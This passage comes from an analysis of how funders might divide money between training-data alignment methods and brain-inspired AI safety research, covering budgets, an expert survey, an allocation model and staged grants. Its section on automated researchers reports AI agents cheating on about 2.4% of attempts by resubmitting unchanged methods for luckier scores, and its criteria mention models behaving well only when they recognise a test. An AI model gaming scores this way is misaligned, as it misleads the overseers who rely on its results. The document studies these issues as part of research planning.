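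If Marblestone and Payne's project began in January 2027 and kept to its schedule, the first mouse map would be ready at the end of 2028 and all five by the end of 2031, which is about the start of Byrnes's 5-to-25-year window. Researchers would then have to work out what the circuits do, turn the results into reward functions and test them on AI. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and still struggle to simulate the animal from it. Wiring maps have been more useful when combined with other data, as in recent models of fruit fly vision.

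The choice of species may be a bigger problem than the schedule. None of the five brains is from a primate, and Byrnes worries that human social instincts could differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Zador and colleagues expect a simulated primate brain in about ten years and a human one in about twenty. The human one would arrive later than most forecasts for advanced AI. They note that projections in fast-moving fields tend to be optimistic over five years but conservative over longer periods.

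Theory and computer experiments could produce results much earlier than large brain-mapping projects. Byrnes developed his account of social instincts mostly by reading existing studies, and AI researchers can test new reward functions in small agents without waiting for a brain map. These results could plausibly arrive in time for a change to a different kind of AI in the early 2030s. Large mapping projects look like a hedge mainly against a change in the 2040s or later.

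### Would it speed up dangerous capabilities?

Zador and colleagues' programme is openly about capabilities. They want robots that adapt to new places, agents that learn for years without forgetting, and a supercomputer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. Mineault and colleagues say that NeuroAI has mostly served capabilities, and see safety as a neglected niche. Zador co-wrote both documents, so a funder can't separate safety work from capabilities work just by choosing which researchers to fund.

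Byrnes's solution is for researchers to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social instincts long before they work out how the cortex learns. In his essay on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, he argues that the reverse order would give developers an algorithm capable of general intelligence without the knowledge of how to make it care about people. He thinks neuroscience is currently following that reverse order, because the researchers who are best at algorithms nearly all study the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex.

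He supports better wiring maps because he expects them to help more with understanding reward than learning. A map of an adult cortex mostly shows what it has learned rather than how it learns, just as a trained network's weights reveal little about how it was trained. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of specialised circuits whose wiring can show what evolution built in.

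The distinction is useful but less clear in practice. A whole-brain map includes the cortex, and Zador and colleagues hope to use such maps to test learning architectures. A map alone may reveal little about learning, but researchers will combine it with recordings of activity. Marblestone and Payne would also publish everything openly, and they promote the maps both as a template for energy-efficient chips and as a resource for alignment.

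Research on rewards can increase capabilities too. Byrnes lists curiosity among the few interesting ideas to come out of reward function design so far, and a curious agent can learn more by exploring without instructions. Zador and colleagues think internal goals like those of animals may be essential for learning in complex environments without exhaustive training data. Byrnes gives reward function design four stars out of five as a research priority, but five when it focuses on ideas relevant to alignment.

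People also disagree about whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Byrnes would like emulations to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI, because people would better understand what they were getting. But he expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AI, and that somebody probably would. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes emulation research but says connectomics might do more good than harm if it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm.

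Neuroscience would do most of its good in the same futures where it could do most of its harm, those in which advanced AI is brain-like. A funder therefore can't discount the capability risk because brain-like AI may never arrive without discounting the benefits too. Research on the cortex will probably neither help nor hurt much if language models lead all the way to advanced AI, but if brain-like AI gets there first, the same research could bring it forward by years and leave less time for work on reward functions.

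The harm that safety funding does also depends on what would happen without it. Government agencies and companies already pay for research on how brains learn, so a small safety grant for the same work would add little to either capabilities or safety. Far fewer people study how the brain calculates its social rewards. Marblestone and Payne plan to label the reward circuits in the third year of their project, after they have mapped a whole mouse brain. A safety funder could pay for that labelling to be done first, and for researchers to work out what the circuits reward.

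## Dividing a budget between the two

A safety funder choosing between labelling reward circuits and another round of tests on training documents needs to know what other funders already pay for. Spending on AI safety is growing fast, and spending on neuroscience is large but unsteady. However, few funders publish how much they spend on either programme.

### Spending on AI safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The post doesn't divide these totals by line of research, but some individual grants are easier to classify. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records $1,557,000 for Timaeus, a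 group that studies how training data and architectures determine the way models generalise. Its work is closer to the data-centric programme than to NeuroAI.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The fund chose 60 projects from over 800 applications, so the average is about £450,000 a project. One grantee, the non-profit LawZero, is building a system that tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser (the software that carries out a learning rule) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to predict which solution training reaches, and perhaps to steer training towards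 aligned solutions. Their research on learning rules has a direct safety aim and doesn't depend on imitating the brain. Applications have closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

AI laboratories also fund outside researchers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of AISI's £27 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners supported a separate AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. These figures exclude what the laboratories spend on their own staff and compute. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own researchers produced much of the evidence on synthetic value data, so total spending on the data-centric programme is higher than the outside grants alone, probably by a lot.

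### Spending on neuroscience

The BRAIN Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), develops tools for studying the brain. Its money comes from a base budget and from the 21st Century Cures Act, which set its yearly contributions in advance. The figures below are in millions of dollars. They come from the initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from a notice by the Society for Neuroscience (SfN), *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

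| Fiscal year | Cures Act | Base budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |

The Cures Act money ends after 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million for the following year to fill the gap.

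Very little of this money goes to safety research. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI*, which reports on a NeuroAI workshop, emphasises brain health, understanding how brains work and building computers that use less energy. It doesn't give a budget for NeuroAI. The Simons Foundation offers up to $2 million a year for four years to a collaboration, directed by Ganguli, on how data, learning dynamics and architecture interact. That work could involve both training-data methods and brain-inspired learning rules, but the foundation presents it as basic science.

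Astera, a non-profit institute, is harder to classify. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, co-founder McCaleb (2026) promised over $1 billion in the coming decade for brain-inspired architectures that would speed up "safe, efficient and aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Astera has also committed at least $600 million over ten years to neuroscience, bringing the combined average to at least $160 million a year. Since the larger commitment pays people to build AGI sooner, a safety funder should count it mainly as capabilities work until its results suggest otherwise. If it succeeds, others will also have more reason to study what a brain-like AI should be rewarded for.

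The Amaranth Foundation employed three contributors to the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, so some of its money clearly goes to safety-motivated NeuroAI. But its *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience* gives only a combined total of over $50 million for NeuroAI, brain ageing, the genetics of centenarians and neurotechnology. Safety labels will probably become less informative as AI philanthropy grows. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, an essay for neurotechnologists, discusses framing new projects to appeal to funders who worry about AGI. A funder should therefore ask what an applicant would do differently if safety were not the aim.

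### What 53 experts thought

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research. They invited 515 people, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The *importance* statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The *tractability* statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25.

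The researchers excluded 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. The areas closest to the two programmes did as follows:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank out of 76 | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing pretraining to make models easier to interpret | 4.00 | 3.80 | 15.2 | 27 | 5 |
| Data auditing, filtering and attribution, and human feedback in pretraining | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.0 | 38 | 4 |
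| Limiting what harmful tasks a model can learn in pretraining | 3.60 | 2.80 | 10.1 | 62 | 5 |
| Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.2 | 75 | 3 |
| Ethics-aware training and fine-tuning | – | – | Excluded | – | Too few |
| Whole-brain emulation | – | – | Excluded | – | Too few |

In the survey, research on implicit bias, a learning rule's tendency to favour one of several solutions that fit the data equally well, came second to last. Whole-brain emulation is the only area on the list that is explicitly about copying the brain. The list doesn't include biologically plausible learning rules or the brain's reward functions, and ethics-aware training, the area closest to synthetic value data, had too few raters. The survey therefore can't rank the two programmes against each other.

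The survey's ranks are also fragile. If one of the four people who rated data auditing had scored its tractability one point higher, its promise would have risen from 14 to 15 and its rank from 38th to joint 28th. A score one point lower would have put it 46th. The survey also closed before *Deep Ignorance* and most of the experiments on synthetic value data came out, which might have changed the scores.

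The two-year horizon counts heavily against slow research. Suppose a rater gives a brain-mapping project 4 for importance but only 2 for tractability, because little would be measurable after two years, so its promise is 8. If the question had allowed ten years, the same rater might have given it 4 for tractability, raising its promise to 16, above every area in the table. The $10 million limit has a similar effect. Marblestone and Payne's brain maps would cost $150 million over five years, so $10 million would pay for a fifteenth of the project. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long or expensive work. A funder who expects advanced AI within a few years might want that, but one who is funding a hedge for the late 2030s should not use these scores to decide.

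### A simple model

Without a usable ranking, a funder has to estimate the value of each programme and then allow for diminishing returns. One simple way is to choose the amounts of new money, m₁ for data-centric work and m₂ for brain-inspired work, that maximise

w₁ ln(S₁ + m₁) + w₂ ln(S₂ + m₂)

where S is what others already spend on each programme and the new amounts add up to the funder's budget, M. The logarithm makes every doubling of spending equally valuable, so going from 5 to 10 helps a programme as much as going from 40 to 80. The weight w combines three guesses:

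w = p × (b − c)

Here p is the chance that the programme matters, b is its benefit if it succeeds, and c is the harm it does by making AI more capable sooner. For brain-inspired work, p depends mostly on how likely brain-like AI is. Most of the harm depends on that too, so c is inside the brackets.

An extra dollar for a programme is worth w/(S + m). If one programme offered more per dollar, the funder could gain by moving money to it, so at the best split the two values are equal. That gives

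S₂ + m₂ = w₂/(w₁ + w₂) × (S₁ + S₂ + M)

In words, each programme's *total* funding should match its share of the weight. If a programme already has more than that, it gets nothing.

In a made-up example, existing spending is 40 on training-data methods and 5 on brain-inspired work, and the new budget is 10, for a total of 55.

| Weight on data | Weight on brain-inspired work | New money for data | New money for brain-inspired work |
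|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 6.75 | 3.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 10 |

Changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 multiplies the smaller programme's grant by twelve, because the weights divide the whole 55 while the funder controls only 10 of it. Each percentage point of weight moves 0.55, or 5.5% of the new budget. Nobody can estimate the chance of brain-like AI, or the harm from studying the cortex, to within ten points. For example, a weight of 0.2 could come from p = 0.25, b = 1 and c = 0.2, and raising c to 0.6 would halve that weight to 0.1.

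The gain from the budget depends much less on the weights than the split does. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, a funder who gives only 0.5 to brain-inspired work still gets 81% of the best possible gain. In the reverse case, a funder who gives it 6 when the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1 gets 82%. A compromise of 3.25 gets about 95% or more either way. A funder who can't choose between the two sets of weights should therefore use their average rather than try to make the weights more precise.

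### Where the model goes wrong

S₂ may be the most important input, because it depends on how much general neuroscience the funder counts. Suppose the funder decides that another 5 of ordinary neuroscience would produce results that safety researchers could use. Existing spending on the smaller programme is then 10 instead of 5, and with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 its grant falls from 6 to 2. If the funder counted 40, the programme would get nothing. Before using the model, a funder therefore needs to estimate how much of the BRAIN Initiative's or Astera's work bears on the question the grant would address.

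Treating brain-inspired work as one programme can also hide the best option. Suppose the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, but 4 of the existing 5 goes to new learning rules, with a weight of 0.04, and 1 goes to reward functions, with a weight of 0.16. The best split then gives 2.5 to data, 7.5 to reward functions and nothing to learning rules. These figures are also invented, but favouring reward functions fits the evidence better than an equal split within the programme would, because researchers have a clearer account of how reward functions might make a brain-like AI safe than of how a learning rule would.

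Treating returns as logarithmic implies that even a small sum buys some progress, which is roughly true of fine-tuning experiments but not of brain maps. A grant of 6 is useless if the smallest worthwhile project costs 30, unless other funders supply the rest. Mineault and colleagues want funders to pursue their proposals in parallel through a coordinated effort, which makes sense for a group that can fund each one at a useful scale. A small funder following the same advice alone would give each proposal too little.

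The formula also assumes the programmes are independent, although better reward functions could help language models too. It ignores when the money arrives as well. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more to organisations than the same money in two years, because they need time to hire.

### AI laboratories

A laboratory has its own training data, unreleased models and reinforcement-learning environments, which outsiders can't buy. It should spend nearly all of its money for these two programmes on data-centric work that needs these resources, such as testing whether value documents keep their effect through its full reinforcement-learning process. The safety budget should pay for work that the laboratory's commercial teams would not do.

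Few AI laboratories can record from neurons better than a university can, so a laboratory that wants to support neuroscience will usually do more good by giving grants or compute than by building its own animal facility. Work on reward functions is an exception, because AI laboratories already have the staff and software to test them.

A laboratory also knows its own plans. If it intends to release agents that keep learning after deployment, it should spend a larger share of its budget on brain-inspired safety work years before outsiders have reason to, and ideally tell them why.

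### Philanthropists

For a philanthropist, the main question is what would happen without the grant. If someone else would fund the same project with probability r, the grant is worth 1 − r times the project's value. For example, a grant for a data experiment worth 10 that a laboratory would probably run anyway (r = 0.8) is worth 2, while a grant for a neuroscience project worth 4 that hardly anyone else would fund (r = 0.1) is worth 3.6. This reasoning favours independent tests of data-centric methods over cheaper versions of what laboratories already do, and work on the brain's social rewards over general research on learning.

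Coefficient Giving reports that staff time limits its grantmaking more than money does, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A smaller donor can help by finding projects that a large funder has no time to investigate. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* is one route for early neuroscience projects, with applications open all year and reviewed quarterly.

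### Public science agencies

Public agencies are better placed than most philanthropists to pay for brain maps and recording equipment, because many fields can use the results and the work may take ten years. But an agency's budget can be cut before the work is finished. The NIH's BRAIN Initiative lost 53% of its funding between 2023 and 2025, and an animal laboratory that loses half its staff can't simply resume its work when funding returns. For slow work, a modest guaranteed sum may be worth more than a larger one that depends on each year's appropriation.

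An agency with a health remit doesn't have to justify brain research as AI safety, and probably shouldn't try. It could make cheap additions to projects it already supports, such as including the hypothalamus and brainstem in recordings that would otherwise cover only the cortex. An agency like AISI has a safety remit and no duty to support neuroscience, so it should judge learning-rule research by its likely effect on AI behaviour. The Stanford optimiser project is a good example because it tests whether predictability gives researchers any practical control.

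### Individual researchers

The model's split doesn't help an individual researcher much, because a person can't usefully spend 6% of a career on neuroscience. Existing skills matter more. Suppose a neuroscientist has five years to work and would need two of them to retrain. Switching leaves three productive years, so it is worthwhile only if a year of training-data work is worth more than 5/3 as much as a year of neuroscience. For someone already trained in machine learning, the retraining time counts against moving into animal research, and the case for doing so would have to be very strong.

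Some projects need both kinds of skill. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes models with about a billion parameters, trained on recordings of animals' neurons and of what the animals see and do. People who can both check the recordings and train the models are scarcer than people who can do only one, and their skills would keep much of their value whichever kind of AI is developed. Researchers without this background should ask whether someone equally good would take the job if they didn't. If so, their contribution lies mostly in the work they would otherwise have done.

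### What automated researchers change

AI systems can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten problems, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score from a separate program. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Models trained with the best-scoring methods also did better than the original models on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

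For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven problems that people had chosen, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent used only about $4 an hour of AI services, excluding training, compared with $150 an hour for a person. At that rate, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960.

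Another experiment tested data-centric work alone. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 by creating training data, without changing the training method. In about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already had some alignment training, so its score wasn't due to the examples alone. In the experiments on small models, a run that restricted the agents' choice of objective or data suggested that the objective mattered more than the data.

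These results give some reason to move people into slow laboratory work, which an AI can't finish overnight. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. If that holds more widely, it is becoming easy to replace people who think up new fine-tuning recipes, but not people who can perform surgery on mice.

But automation also makes some human work on data-centric methods more valuable. The agents need tests to optimise against, and those that optimised against only one benchmark didn't find methods that generalised. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's documents lost most of their effect. *Automated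 alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that where the quality of research is hard to judge, automated work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even without sabotage. Moving alignment researchers to neuroscience would leave fewer people to look for those errors.

Automation could also leave less time for slow experiments, so it makes sense for funders to start now on the parts of a brain project that need calendar time, such as raising animals and imaging tissue. They can delay the parts that future AI may do cheaply, such as tracing neurons and fitting models.

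How automation affects the best division of money depends on who can use the agents. In the logarithmic model, if automation makes every dollar of data-centric work k times as productive, it adds w₁ ln k to the total whatever the split, so the best division stays the same. If it doubles the productivity of only the new data-centric money, the best brain-inspired grant falls from 6 to 2, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If only the laboratories can run the agents, and this is equivalent to raising their existing data spending from 40 to 60, brain-inspired work should get the whole 10. Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, and the agents are cheap, so for now outside funders can use them too. That weakens the argument that automation should lead these funders to shift money towards neuroscience.

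### Paying in stages

When a funder is this unsure of the weights, it's better to fund a pilot before committing most of the money. Suppose a research direction has a 10% chance of working and would be worth 40 if it did. A pilot costs 1, and the full programme after it costs 10. Paying for both at the start costs 11 for an expected benefit of 4. Paying for the pilot and continuing only if it succeeds costs 2 on average (1 + 0.1 × 10), for the same expected benefit.

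That calculation assumes a pilot that is always right. If it also wrongly approves a fifth of the directions that don't work, the expected cost rises by 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, which removes nearly all of the net benefit. Running only one training run per condition makes a pilot cheaper, but the resulting errors cost more than it saves.

Some alignment funding is already staged. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, with $108 million guaranteed and $52 million conditional on hiring and compute needs. The conditional money therefore depends on whether Resolution can use it rather than on whether its ideas work. *When you donate can matter more than where* describes how Timaeus grew in smaller steps. It started with $143,000 in 2023, received a $455,000 grant later that year, and received grants of $2 million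 and $1.5 million in 2025. Timaeus has since announced a merger into Resolution. Funding in smaller steps lets funders see some work before they pay for more, but frequent fundraising takes up researchers' time, so each stage should last long enough to produce a result.

For the two programmes, the conditions could look like this:

| Work | Raise funding if | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|
| Value documents | Better behaviour survives long reinforcement learning, on hidden tasks where it costs reward | The gain disappears in repeated runs, or appears only when the model recognises a test |
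| Attribution | Removing the highest-ranked documents changes behaviour more than removing those a simple classifier picks | It can't find documents that researchers planted |
| Learning rules | A rule changes which values a model acts on by more than a new seed or step size does, and the effect holds in larger models | Equally accurate models behave alike, or a few clearer examples remove the difference |
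| Reward functions | Agents stay honest when nobody can catch them lying, including in unfamiliar environments | More capable agents keep finding ways to earn the reward without the intended behaviour |
| Reward-circuit mapping | A circuit found in one animal predicts social behaviour in another species | The data can't distinguish between rival reward functions, or the finish date slips past the period the hedge was for |

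Before the first payment, a funder should write these conditions down, set a numerical threshold for each "more than", and appoint a separate team to judge the result. After a failed stage, it should keep paying a laboratory's core staff long enough for them to publish the negative result. Otherwise grantees have a strong reason to describe every pilot as promising.

Large research tools such as brain maps are harder to fund in stages, because half a map is worth much less than half the price of a whole one. A funder can still divide the work by region. For example, it could fund labelling the circuits in one mouse hypothalamus and see whether that helps researchers write down a reward function before paying to map five whole brains.

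Some events should change funding before any grantee reports results. If a major developer announced an agent whose values came mostly from a reward function and whose weights kept changing after release, the share of funding for brain-inspired safety work should rise immediately. Most of the new money should go to work on reward functions, because a mapping project would probably start too late.
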